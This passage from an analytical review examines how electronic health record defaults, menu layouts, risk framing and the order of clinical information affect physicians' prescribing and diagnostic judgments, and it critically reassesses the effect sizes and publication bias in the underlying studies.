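Researchers have often changed defaults without announcing it, partly because they feared that clinicians who knew would deliberately override the new number. *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*, by Johnson, Lu and colleagues, describes an announced change at UCSF. In March 2021, after two emails to all prescribers and announcements at two staff meetings, the emergency department lowered its default for six common opioids from 20 tablets to 12. The average prescription fell from 14.0 tablets to 12.0, with the drop estimated at between 1.4 and 2.6 tablets.

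Montoy's trial, which tested unannounced changes partly in the same department, implies that a cut of that size would produce a drop of 0.6 to 1.5 tablets. The announced change therefore did at least as well as an unannounced one probably would have. It may have done slightly better because the emails persuaded people or because prescribing was already falling, but Johnson and colleagues had no unannounced group for comparison, so they couldn't tell. They also don't know how many clinicians noticed the announcements, though each staff meeting drew 10 to 12 people.

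Nurse practitioners and physician assistants reduced their prescriptions by more than two tablets, and physicians reduced theirs by 1.2. Physicians were averaging only 12.2 tablets before the change and had little to cut, so their smaller reduction does not necessarily mean that they resisted more.

A default can work even when physicians aren't told what it is, as it did with surgeons at the University of Michigan who failed to notice their new default of 12 opioid doses. The chief of their service had emailed them that the order set was changing, but not how. *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2022) compared their young tonsillectomy patients with those of another service in the same institution, which kept the old settings. Among the surgeons' patients, 1 of 70 received exactly 12 doses before the change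 and 27 of 61 did after it. On the other service, the number went from 2 of 46 to none of 60. The adjusted difference was 45.5 percentage points (32.2 to 58.8).

Unlike most hospitals, this one had chosen its default number of doses by asking earlier patients how many they took. The median was 6.5, and a quarter of patients took more than about 14. Patients reported no worse pain control after the change. The researchers found no significant difference in refills, but they estimated an increase of 22.6 points, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 45.5, so it's possible that many more patients needed a second prescription.

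### Defaults that made little difference

Some changes had little effect, or had an effect at only one site. *Implementing Electronic Health Record Default Settings to Reduce Opioid Overprescribing* describes a pilot in which two health systems introduced a default of 15 pills. At one, the share of prescriptions for 15 pills rose from 15.9% to 37.2%. At the other, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2%, which could be due to chance. Most prescribers were unaware of the change and said they based their decisions on the patient, not the default, much as some of the Michigan surgeons did.

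More 15-pill prescriptions do not necessarily mean fewer pills overall, because clinicians who would have prescribed 10 may also accept 15. In their review, Last and colleagues mention a study in which 15-pill prescriptions became more common but the total quantity prescribed did not change.

Ancker and colleagues also studied a group of community clinics, the Institute for Family Health. About 44% of new prescriptions there were already for 12 tablets or fewer, and the default raised that share by 7 percentage points (margin of error −2 to 17), which was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest a ceiling effect, but 44% leaves plenty of room for an increase, and the margin of error includes the 11-point increase found at Weill Cornell. The old settings may explain the difference better. The clinics had used blank fields, while many of Weill Cornell's forms had defaulted to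 7 or 30 days' supply, and in the California trial much of the benefit came from removing a high default.

The clinics' result also provides a little evidence about whether saving effort changes prescribing. Before the change, every opioid prescription took 24 keystrokes. Afterwards, a prescription that accepted the default took 9, and any other still took 24. Clinicians wrote 148 prescriptions for 12 tablets or fewer in the six months before the change and 147 in the six months after. Opioid prescribing was falling overall, so the default may have had some influence despite the similar counts, but saving 15 keystrokes evidently did not persuade many clinicians to use it.

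Results for antibiotics were similarly split. Henry Ford Health in Michigan created prescriptions for common infections with the dose and duration already filled in. In its emergency departments, where clinicians also received training, the share of antibiotic prescriptions that were optimal rose from 8% to 23%. In primary care it rose from 25% to 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Veve, Arena and colleagues (2025), in *Things I wish I knew when implementing an ambulatory antimicrobial stewardship program*, suspected that primary care clinicians were bypassing the new prescriptions by using their own saved lists of favourites. The saved lists may have been part of the problem, but the evidence is weak. When the team removed them for one class of antibiotics, optimal prescribing rose from 39% to 48%, which was also not a statistically significant change.

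Even in the emergency departments, more than three-quarters of prescriptions were still suboptimal after the change. These studies judged prescriptions against a standard instead of counting how many matched the default, and the result is less impressive than the uptake figures usually reported.

### Reviews of nudges and the missing null results

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing financial incentives. A 2021 review by Last and colleagues covered 39 studies that tested 48 nudges on clinicians. It reports that 33 of the 48 nudges, or 73%, were significantly effective, although 33 out of 48 is 69%. All six nudges that changed a default worked, as did 14 of the 22 that framed information, often by comparing clinicians with their peers. None of the four that only provided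 information worked.

Counting significant results in this way ignores the size of the effects, and the studies varied in quality. Only 14 were randomized trials, and 23 were before-and-after comparisons. The reviewers rated 13 as having a low risk of bias on every criterion. Twelve came from one research team in one health system. Many also included some teaching, such as a reminder of the guidelines, so the nudge may not have caused the whole effect.

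*Enhancing goals of care discussions*, the meta-analysis of nudges towards conversations about the aims of treatment, gives some indication of how much study design matters. Its odds ratio was 3.3 overall but 2.20 for the randomized trials alone. From a starting rate of 5%, the overall figure would mean an increase to about 15%, and the figure for randomized trials an increase to about 10%.

Publication bias may inflate the numbers further. If researchers and journals publish successes more readily than failures, the average published effect will be higher than the true average. Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges on all sorts of people and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Two groups then reanalysed the data with models that estimate how many unfavourable results are missing and correct the average for them. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence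 for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, got 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, got −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about behavioural measures for the climate in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

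Some nudges might work even though the average effect is roughly zero. Maier's team said so in their original letter, as PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging once accounting for publication* notes. Data Colada later objected that the pooled studies were too different for their average, corrected or not, to mean much. A recycling poster and a preselected heart monitor, for example, are both called nudges but have little else in common. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier's team agreed that the variation was an important issue.

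Last and colleagues were less worried about publication bias in their review because so many of the results were not significant. This offers some reassurance about nudges in general, but not about defaults, because all six defaults in the review succeeded. The hospital review that described the platelet test also found that all nine of its default changes worked, and it rated three of the studies as having a serious risk of bias.

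The null results for defaults described above were all reported alongside a success. The pilot and the New York study each had another site where the default worked, and at Henry Ford it worked in the emergency departments. Veve and colleagues remark that the medical literature favours success and leaves others to "fail in silence". A hospital that changed a single default and saw no effect would have had little reason to publish.

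Selective publication cannot explain the largest effects. A fall from 79% to 21% among more than a thousand patients is too large to be chance, however many other hospitals tried something similar and didn't publish the results. But selective publication does make the telemetry result a poor guide to what the next hospital should expect from its own default. It also makes the smaller effects, particularly those from studies without a control group, considerably less certain than their margins of error imply.

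## Experiments with written cases on menu layout and the wording of risks

In experiments with vignettes, or short written cases, every physician reads about the same patient and chooses from the same treatments, and researchers randomly vary only the presentation. If physicians who see different versions choose differently by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the presentation. In working software, physicians prescribe for different patients, so researchers have to average over hundreds or thousands of orders to see what a default does. Vignettes also let researchers test wordings that no hospital would try on real patients. The drawback is that no patient gets the treatment the physician picks.

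### Grouping the items on a menu

Tannenbaum and colleagues used this method in 2015 to test prescription menus. They sent seven vignettes about acute respiratory infections to 166 primary care providers around Chicago, and 84 replied. For patients who did not need an antibiotic, the menu listed over-the-counter remedies and prescription drugs. For those who did, it listed narrow-spectrum antibiotics, which act on a limited range of bacteria, and broad-spectrum ones, which act on many.

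Each menu came in two layouts that offered the same drugs. One gave every milder treatment its own line and put the aggressive treatments (the prescription drugs or the broad-spectrum antibiotics) on a single line. The other did the reverse. Providers chose an aggressive treatment 32.5% of the time when those treatments shared a line and 43.7% of the time when each had its own, a difference of about 11 percentage points (margin of error from 3 to 20 points), according to Soon, Traeger and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of two behavioural 'nudging' interventions on management decisions*.

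The usual explanation is partition dependence. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* explains that people tend to spread their choices across the options they see, whether single items or groups, so regrouping the same items changes what they pick. Suppose a menu lists three mild drugs separately and three strong ones on a shared line. Someone who spread her choices evenly over the four lines would pick a strong drug a quarter of the time, and three-quarters of the time if the layout were reversed. The Chicago providers' choices shifted by 11 points rather than 50, so their medical judgment evidently mattered much more than the layout.

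"Spreading choices" is also a slightly odd description of treating one sore throat, since the physician isn't picking several items and trying to vary them, as someone ordering several bottles of wine might. The separate lines may make some drugs easier to notice, or they may look like a recommendation, a possibility that *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) raises.

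Soon and colleagues tried a similar layout on 120 Australian general practitioners (GPs), each of whom read four cases of low back pain. Two cases asked about imaging and two about medicines. Every menu had six options, three that followed guidelines and three "low-value" ones that offer patients little or no benefit, or too little for their cost. The researchers randomly gave each GP one of four menus:

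- all six options in a vertical list
- the low-value options in a horizontal row beneath the others
- the low-value options hidden until the GP clicked to see more
- the low-value options hidden, and then shown in a horizontal row

With the ordinary list, GPs chose at least one low-value option in 42.5% of cases. The horizontal row made no difference (the other figures imply a rate of about 45%). Hiding the options lowered the rate to 30%, or 31% when they then appeared in a row. Soon and colleagues describe the GPs as 44% less likely to choose low-value care when the options were hidden, but their odds ratio of 0.56 means that the odds fell by 44%. Across all the menus, the rate fell by just under a third, from 43.9% to 30.5%.

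Soon and colleagues were surprised that the row had no effect. They suggest that GPs may have firm views about the value of a scan for back pain, whereas the Chicago providers may have cared less about which antibiotic they chose. They also note that Tannenbaum's groups were natural categories, such as broad-spectrum antibiotics, while their own row mixed different kinds of options. Either explanation could be right, and the first fits the idea that presentation matters most when preferences are weak.

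However, the two results may be consistent. Tannenbaum compared two layouts that shifted choices in opposite directions, while Soon compared a row with a neutral list. If the two Chicago layouts had equally large effects, each shifted choices by 5 or 6 points relative to a neutral menu. The margin of error in the Australian study allows for a reduction of up to about 8 points, so the study rules out a large effect of the row but not one of 5 or 6 points.

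It is unclear whether hiding the options affected only the GPs who did not always look at them. Most of the GPs with a hidden menu (71.6%) clicked to see the rest of it in every case. If they then chose as other GPs did, and the remaining GPs never saw the low-value options, the rate would have been 31%, almost exactly what the researchers observed. So the GPs who did not always click could account for the whole effect. But a GP who already meant to follow the guideline had no reason to click. If most of these GPs were like that, the hidden menu must also have influenced some GPs who looked at every option.

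After choosing, the GPs rated how likely they would be to recommend each option, this time from an ordinary list. Those who had used the hidden menu rated the low-value options only slightly lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The menu may have changed their choices without much changing their opinions of the options. Soon and colleagues also expected GPs who scored poorly on a short test of reflective thinking to be easier to influence. The hidden menu reduced low-value choices by 19 points among low scorers and 11 points among the others, but only 17 low scorers saw it, so this difference is weak evidence.

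### Adding an alternative

Altinger and colleagues varied the number of items rather than their arrangement. In one of their two vignettes, a patient with chronic back pain asks for another three days of the opioid oxycodone, and an alert suggests a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) instead. When the alert named one such drug, 30.5% of the American primary care physicians switched to it. When it named two or more, 56.4% switched to one of them. Across both vignettes and all 402 physicians, the figures were 44.0% and 62.1%.

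With two, three and four alternatives, the switching rates were 55.2%, 58.8% and 55.2%, whereas random picking would have produced rates of 67%, 75% and 80%. The increase came entirely from the second drug. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have mentally sorted the options into NSAIDs and everything else. They might then have taken the presence of two NSAIDs as advice to use that class of drug, or considered which NSAID to prescribe instead of whether to prescribe one.

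A well-known earlier experiment had found the opposite. In 1995 Redelmeier and Shafir reported that 47% of physicians chose to try a drug when offered one, but only 28% did when offered two. They concluded that the harder choice led physicians to keep their existing plan. Altinger's other vignette used an updated version of the same case, about a patient with hip osteoarthritis awaiting referral to a surgeon. The figures were 57.5% with one drug and 67.8% with two.

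In the new trial, women made up 58% of the physicians shown one alternative and 41% of the others, a bigger gap than random assignment would normally produce. After randomization, the survey company removed 49 responses that were too hasty or failed attention checks, which may have unbalanced the groups. Gender alone could not produce the 18-point difference in choices, but other imbalances might have contributed. Two careful experiments have produced opposite results, so it seems unwise to draw a general rule about physicians from either.

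### Surgery or radiation

The most famous vignette experiment on wording is *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky. They asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reproduces the wording. In the mortality version, of 100 people who have surgery, 10 die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. For radiation the numbers are 0, 23 and 78. The survival version gives the same outcomes as the number of people still alive, which is 90, 68 and 34 with surgery and 100, 77 and 22 with radiation. Surgery is more dangerous at first but leaves more people alive after five years.

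Among physicians, 84% chose surgery when they read about survival and 50% when they read about deaths. These figures come from *Puzzle*, a page on Statistics.com that calls the respondents surgeons, although they are physicians in the original abstract. Macchi and Zulato give figures for all three groups together, 75% for the survival wording and 58% for the wording about deaths.

McNeil and colleagues also varied whether they named the treatments and whether they gave life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving to each date. The two pairs of figures probably cover different combinations of these versions, so comparing them does not establish that physicians were twice as easy to influence as everyone else. In their abstract, the researchers report only that the wording made a substantial difference in all three groups.

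McNeil's explanation was that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. The early deaths therefore put people off surgery more in the mortality version.

This experiment tested professional judgment only indirectly, because the physicians imagined being patients and chose for themselves. Doctors learn in training what a lung operation involves, but not how much they should be willing to risk this month for a better chance of being alive in five years. If McNeil had asked what they would recommend to a patient, they might have relied on a guideline or their usual practice, and the wording might have mattered less. Prior beliefs certainly had some effect, since all three groups favoured surgery more when they knew which treatment was which.

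### Numbers that do not add up

Macchi and Zulato suspected that many people had misread the mortality version. They first repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, 50 each from medicine, statistics and other subjects. Of the students who read about survival, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% of those who read about deaths, and the wording had a significant effect in all three groups. But several students complained that the figures were wrong, because they had added 10, 32 and 66 and got 108 deaths among 100 patients.

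The death figures are cumulative, so the 32 deaths by one year include the 10 during treatment. A reader who adds them up gets 108 deaths for surgery and 101 for radiation, so radiation seems better in the long run when it is worse. The survival version is much harder to misread this way, because the 68 people alive after a year are obviously among the 90 who survived treatment.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the mortality version to say that 10 people die during surgery, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. Of those who read it, 71.1% chose surgery, compared with 73.3% of those who read a similarly clarified survival version. With the original wording, 22.2% chose surgery after reading the mortality version and 64.4% after reading the survival version.

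A third experiment gave 430 people only mortality figures. With the original numbers, 17.0% chose surgery and about half said the figures were wrong. With the rewritten numbers, 68.5% chose surgery and 11.4% thought there was a mistake. Of those who chose radiation with the original numbers, 45.3% gave its long-term benefit as their reason. Since fewer people are alive five years after radiation than after surgery, this is strong evidence that they misread the figures.

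Macchi and Zulato's study is weaker evidence that wording has no effect once people understand the numbers. Only 45 students read each of the rewritten versions, so the 2-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The study could have missed an effect as large as the 17 points that separated McNeil's respondents overall. They also did not test practising physicians, who may be more used to cumulative survival figures. Half of McNeil's physicians still chose surgery after reading about deaths, compared with a fifth of the Milan students, so perhaps fewer of the physicians made the mistake. If so, some of the physicians' 34-point difference remains unexplained.

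The effect of wording can also depend on the patient. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, a doctoral dissertation by Roswarski, the wording influenced physicians' treatment choices for patients with haemophilia but not for patients who injected drugs. The physicians may have had stronger views about the second group, which would make them less sensitive to the wording but not necessarily lead to better decisions.

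### Relative and absolute risk

A drug's benefit can also look large or small depending on what a writer compares it with. Suppose 2 in 100 patients with a certain risk profile will die of heart disease within ten years, and a drug lowers this to 1 in 100. The relative risk reduction is 50%, because the drug prevents half of the deaths. The absolute risk reduction is 1 percentage point, because one fewer person in 100 dies. This means 100 people have to take the drug for ten years to prevent one death.

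Forrow and colleagues (1992) found that physicians were more inclined to treat when they read a result in relative terms than when they read the same result in absolute terms. Berthet (2022) lists this tendency as "relative risk bias" in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*.

*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* shows how much the wording of a drug's benefit can affect GPs' decisions. GPs imagined that they were a 55-year-old woman deciding whether to take a drug. 68% said they would take it when its benefit was described as a 50% cut in the risk of cardiovascular death over ten years, but 18% did when the same benefit was described as an increase from 98% to 99% in the chance of avoiding such a death. For a 60-year-old man with several risk factors, describing the benefit as a 33% reduction in the risk of a cardiovascular event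 persuaded 86% of GPs, while describing it as the equivalent increase in his chance of avoiding one persuaded 16%.

These gaps are very large, but the two questions do not contain the same information. A drug that halves a risk might lower it from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%, and most people would find the second reduction much more attractive. Expertise ought to help here, because a GP who knew how rarely 55-year-old women die of heart disease could have estimated the baseline risk. Either most of the GPs didn't do so, or they thought a reduction from 2% to 1% was worth having until they saw it written as an increase from 98% to 99%.

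An experiment that Berthet cites makes a fairer comparison. It gave 1,431 doctors the results of an imaginary trial in which a new drug saved more lives than an old one but had more side effects. Some doctors read that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one, and 51.8% of these doctors rated the new drug as more effective. Others read that 4% died on the new drug and 6% on the old one, and 68.3% of them rated the new drug as more effective. The two descriptions are equivalent, so the 16.5-point difference is a true framing effect. When doctors read only that the new drug reduced deaths by a third, 93.8% rated it as more effective. Among doctors who received all three descriptions, 69.8% did, nearly the same share as among those who read only the death rates.

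The researchers treated the answer of the fully informed doctors as the standard and concluded that the relative figure was the most misleading. But which format was misleading depends on what the doctors took the question to mean. The researchers' conclusion makes sense if the doctors were judging how much better the drug was. The question, however, was whether the drug was more effective, and it is if 4% die instead of 6%. On that literal reading, the most doctors answered correctly when given the relative figure. Presumably many of those who answered otherwise thought a 2-point difference too small to count, or put it down to chance.

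### Steering a diagnosis

The way a case is described can also influence which illnesses a doctor considers. In *Framing of clinical information affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy* (2019), Popovich and colleagues gave three written cases to specialists and trainees in emergency and internal medicine. Two cases came in two versions with identical objective facts, one written to suggest a particular diagnosis and the other to lead away from it. The third case was the same for everyone and measured how cautious each doctor was.

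One of the diagnoses was pulmonary embolus, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill quickly. Every doctor who read the version suggesting a clot listed it as a possible diagnosis, compared with half of those who read the other version. The wording also affected which tests they ordered. Senior doctors were no less affected than junior ones, and the doctors' general level of caution did not explain the result.

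JournalFeed's *Framing Bias* reports that the odds of considering a clot were 79 times higher with the suggestive version, with a margin of error from 4.4 to 1,403. This ratio sounds far more dramatic than the rise from 50% to 100% that it describes. When everyone in a group gives the same answer, the odds are infinite, so statisticians have to adjust the numbers to calculate an odds ratio. With only 69 participants, the result depends heavily on that adjustment. The percentages are a better guide, although they are also imprecise in a study this small. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference between senior and junior doctors.

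Unlike most of the other experiments, this one comes close to showing that doctors made errors. Doctors who saw the same symptoms disagreed about whether a potentially fatal clot was worth considering, and a doctor who never considers a clot will not test for it. Still, a version of the case that makes every doctor think of a clot may also lead to unnecessary scans. Writers who rephrase a case can also easily change the order of its facts, which other experiments vary separately.

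### How far to trust hypothetical choices

Berthet points out that the evidence of bias in medicine comes mainly from vignettes, whose results may not carry over to real practice. A careless answer to a vignette has no consequences for the physician or a patient. The Australian GPs received 40 dollars for a survey meant to take 15 minutes. They might think harder about a real patient and so be less influenced by the layout of a menu.

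But a survey lacks some of the pressures of real practice. A GP answering at her desk has no patients waiting and can reread the case. If presentation most affects people who are tired or in a hurry, vignettes could just as well underestimate its effect.

The available comparisons of menu vignettes with practice are fairly reassuring. Based on a study of how GPs treat back pain, Soon and colleagues had expected GPs to choose low-value care in about 45% of cases, and the rate with the ordinary menu was 42.5%. The effect of hiding options also has a parallel in working software, where generic prescribing rose by 5 percentage points when the University of Pennsylvania moved brand-name drugs to a separate tab. That is less than the 13-point effect in the vignettes, but the decisions were different and most of the Pennsylvania prescriptions were already generic.

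The wording of risks has had much less testing in practice. By 1999 researchers had published at least twelve articles on randomized trials of how framing affects doctors, but none had measured what the doctors went on to do. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting (1989) studied real decisions by 100 patients and physicians about further treatment for breast cancer. They found no significant link between how physicians described the outcomes and which treatment patients chose, and concluded that other factors weaken the effect of framing in real consultations. They may be right, but the study could not test this well because the physicians tended to describe outcomes in the same way to every patient. It also did not test how wording affects physicians' own judgments.

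Consultations also give physicians chances to correct a first impression. JournalFeed notes that a doctor in practice could examine Popovich's patient and ask more questions. This should help in many cases, although a doctor who has not thought of a clot may not ask about a swollen leg. Soon and colleagues suggest that the effect of a menu might wear off during a long conversation. If so, the point in the consultation at which the menu appeared would matter a great deal.

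The decisions in these experiments had no real consequences, which limits how confidently anyone can apply the size of the difference between groups to a clinic. This can't explain why one group chose surgery more often, because it was true of both groups.

### When the wording is a clue

The other main objection is that physicians may have good reason to respond to wording, because people's word choices partly reflect what they believe. A colleague who describes a patient's breathlessness in a way that suggests a clot probably suspects one, and a surgeon who says that ten in a hundred die may be giving a warning. The psychologists Sher and McKenzie, whose work Macchi and Zulato cite, call this information leakage. On this view, a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions.

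In the experiments, the wording contained no such clue, because the researchers had assigned it at random, but the physicians couldn't be expected to know that. Popovich's doctors may have been using a habit that serves them well with real colleagues, in which case they were not being unreasonable. Similarly, a GP who took the layout of Soon's menu as a hint was following good advice, because the menu hid the options that guidelines advise against.

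An experimenter could test this explanation by telling physicians that a coin toss had decided the wording. If the wording affects them only through what they infer about the speaker, the effect should disappear. In the Dutch pension experiment, most of the default's effect remained after any implied advice was removed. This suggests that inference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the respondents were not physicians. Inference also does not easily explain the answers of the Milan students who thought that 108 people out of 100 had died.

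Even when physicians sensibly infer something from wording or layout, the inference is only as good as the knowledge and motives of whoever chose it. A referring doctor has seen the patient, but the committee that laid out a menu last year has not, and a company advertising a drug may prefer the relative risk figure because it sounds more impressive. A physician who trusts all three equally, or who gives the wording of AI advice the same trust, will sometimes treat an arbitrary or self-interested choice of wording or layout as evidence about her patient.

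## Experiments on the order in which physicians receive clinical information

A physician learns about a patient one fact at a time, and the order often depends on chance. Laboratory results may arrive before or after she examines the patient, and the patient may mention an old illness early or late in the conversation. To test whether the order affects physicians' decisions, researchers give two groups of physicians the same written case, with the information in a different order for each group.

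### Why order should make no difference

The usual standard for these experiments is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For two findings it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of one finding × likelihood ratio of the other

The prior odds are the odds of disease before the physician learns the findings, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A finding's likelihood ratio is its frequency among patients with the disease divided by its frequency among patients without it.

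Suppose a physician thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having an infection, or odds of 1. She then learns of a symptom that is four times as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones, which raises the odds to 4, or a probability of 80%. A test result that is only a quarter as common in infected patients then brings the odds back to 1, or 50%. If she gets the test result first, her estimate falls to 20% and then rises to 50%. Her final estimate should be the same either way, because multiplying the odds by the same two numbers gives the same product in any order.

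Clinical findings often overlap. A patient who feels feverish will usually have a raised temperature too, so whichever fact the physician learns second adds little to the first. She can therefore reasonably give the same fact more weight when it comes early than when it comes late. But the two likelihood ratios, correctly calculated, still multiply to the same total in either order, so the fair test is whether the two groups' final estimates differ.

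### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 the decision researchers Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model of how people depart from this standard. In their model, people adjust their current belief with each new piece of evidence, by an amount that depends on how strong the belief already is. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same piece of contrary evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Supporting evidence raises a strong belief less than a weak one, according to Ibrahim and Shehata's *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (1993).

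In one version of the model, both the belief and the strength of the evidence are numbers from 0 to 1:

- evidence for: new belief = old belief + strength × (1 − old belief)
- evidence against: new belief = old belief − strength × old belief

If a belief starts at 0.5, supporting evidence with a strength of 0.6 closes 60% of the distance to certainty and raises the belief to 0.8. Opposing evidence of the same strength then removes 60% of the belief, which lowers it to 0.32. If the opposing evidence comes first, the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.2, then rises by 60% of the remaining distance to 1, reaching 0.68.

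The first step in each sequence moves the belief from 50% to either 80% or 20%, as in the infection example. At the second step, Bayes' rule returns the belief to 50%, but the model moves it past 50%. The model therefore produces a recency effect, in which the information that comes last has more influence.

In the model, the gap between the two orders always equals the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the starting belief. The order effect should therefore be large when the evidence on both sides is strong and very small when it is weak. If both pieces of evidence point the same way, the model predicts no order effect, because closing 60% of the distance to certainty and then 20% of what remains gives the same result as closing 20% and then 60%. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence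 conflicted, and stronger recency when the conflicting pieces differed more in value. Recency persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task.

All this applies when people give an estimate after each piece of evidence. When they give only one estimate, at the end, the model predicts primacy, on the assumption that they anchor on the first piece and adjust once for everything that follows.

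### A history of lung cancer, told first or last

Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, tested both predictions on family physicians. The physicians read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a new neurological disturbance that had passed, and a normal CT scan of the head. They estimated the probability of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. The history of lung cancer is a reason to suspect a tumour because lung cancer often spreads to the brain.

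Physicians who read about the cancer at the end of the case gave the transient attack a lower probability than those who read about it at the beginning, apparently because they gave the cancer more weight when it came last. The order had this effect when physicians gave an estimate after each piece of information, as the model predicts, but also when they gave a single estimate at the end, where the model predicts the opposite.

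A physician reading a case plausibly revises her opinion as she goes, whether or not anyone asks her to, since forming a provisional diagnosis while still listening is a large part of clinical work. The model's defenders could make this reply, but it weakens the model. If people who give one final answer may or may not have been updating all along, either primacy or recency would fit the model, unless a researcher can tell in advance who updates while reading.

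Both more and less experienced physicians showed recency, which is evidence that practice doesn't remove the effect. The experiment can't show what medical training does, because every participant was a doctor. Experiments on moral dilemmas, by contrast, have compared philosophers with non-philosophers. Expertise might make people slower to change their minds without stopping order from affecting them. In *Time for an update* (2024), a study of how people revise their beliefs after reading made-up research results, those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic revised their beliefs less, but participants still tended to give the latest result more weight than earlier ones.

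Neither group of Chapman's physicians was necessarily wrong about the patient. In an earlier experiment, *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease*, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1995) compared physicians' answers with a Bayesian calculation. One group of family physicians read the patient's past medical history before all the other information, and another group read it last. The two groups reached markedly different conclusions about the most likely diagnosis, and those who read the history first considered it much less significant than those who read it last.

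The researchers asked for judgments at several points to find where the physicians went wrong. In both groups the main error was in the prior probability, the estimate of how likely each disease was before any tests. The physicians were better at judging how accurate a test was and at revising their opinions after seeing the result. Previous research had found that physicians largely ignored the past history when assessing new symptoms. If that is their usual mistake, hearing the history last may have partly corrected it, so the order that influenced their judgments more may also have been the better one.

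### Laboratory results before or after the examination

Physicians might be harder to influence in a case they see every week. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, sent a questionnaire to 400 randomly selected family physicians and got usable answers from 315. It described a young woman with sudden pain on urinating, a common reason to suspect a urinary tract infection. Her history and physical examination supported that diagnosis, and her laboratory results did not. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of the two orders and asked for the probability of an infection at every step. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) gives the estimates halfway through:

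| Order of information | After the complaint | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination, then laboratory | 67% | 78% | 51% |
| Laboratory, then history and examination | 68% | 44% | 59% |

The final estimates differ by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 16 points. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the difference, because the case is on paper and has only two parts.

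These figures also allow a rough test of the theory. Each group's first revision shows how much weight the physicians gave that information on its own. The history and examination raised the estimate from 67% to 78%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, and the laboratory results lowered it from 68% to 44%, a ratio of about 0.37. Applying both ratios to the starting odds gives 57% in either order. In the belief-adjustment model, the history and examination closed about a third of the distance to certainty and the laboratory results removed 35% of the existing belief, so the model predicts final estimates of 51% when the laboratory results come last and 62% when they come first.

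The model predicts the physicians' actual answers of 51% and 59% well, especially since those answers were not used to set its strengths. The Bayesian figure of 57% is less certain because it treats the two kinds of information as independent. If it is about right, most of the error came from physicians who saw the laboratory results last and reacted too strongly to them. Bergus and colleagues instead emphasize their finding that physicians gave the history and examination more weight when these came last. Both effects can be present, and this calculation uses group averages, so it need not match an average of individual physicians' likelihood ratios.

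*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* explains recency in the infection case with mathematics borrowed from quantum theory, but makes no claim about the physics of the brain. In this model, a physician considers the history from one point of view and the laboratory results from another, and cannot take up both at once. Changing her point of view alters her belief, and the last point of view she adopts has the most influence. In an experiment with 291 people judging fictitious criminal cases, the model fitted the answers better than two earlier models with the same number of adjustable parameters. This result favours the quantum model, but the infection case is too simple, and its averages too few, to distinguish it from belief adjustment.

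### Could the order be a clue?

Physicians might have a good reason to respond to order, as they might to wording. Doctors usually give a patient's past history before the examination and test results, so a physician who reads about lung cancer only at the end of a case may suppose that the writer held it back because it was the key to the diagnosis.

People draw conclusions from how someone chooses to present evidence. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, had 723 participants judge whether five hidden sticks were longer or shorter than five inches on average. A contestant with a known interest in one answer chose one stick to show them. About two-thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their most persuasive stick. When these participants saw a stick that only slightly favoured the contestant's side, their judgments moved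 towards the other side, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants stayed at 50.1. The experiment tested the choice of evidence rather than its order, but a physician could reason about order in the same way.

This explanation fits the lung cancer case better than the infection case. Laboratory results normally come after the history and examination, so putting them last in the infection case was not unusual. Yet if the rough Bayesian figure is right, physicians' estimates were further from it in that order than in the other.

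An 8-point difference may also matter less than it seems. The questionnaire asked about probability, and the difference would change what a physician does only if her threshold for treating an infection fell between the two estimates. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, a survey of primary care practitioners, found that they overestimated the probability of disease by 2 to 10 times, which is a bigger problem than the effect of order. Most of the error came from their estimates before any test, as in the 1995 experiment. Some practitioners said that they did not usually think in probabilities, but many said that they would treat the diseases whose likelihood they had overestimated.

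### How an early diagnosis affects the reading of later facts

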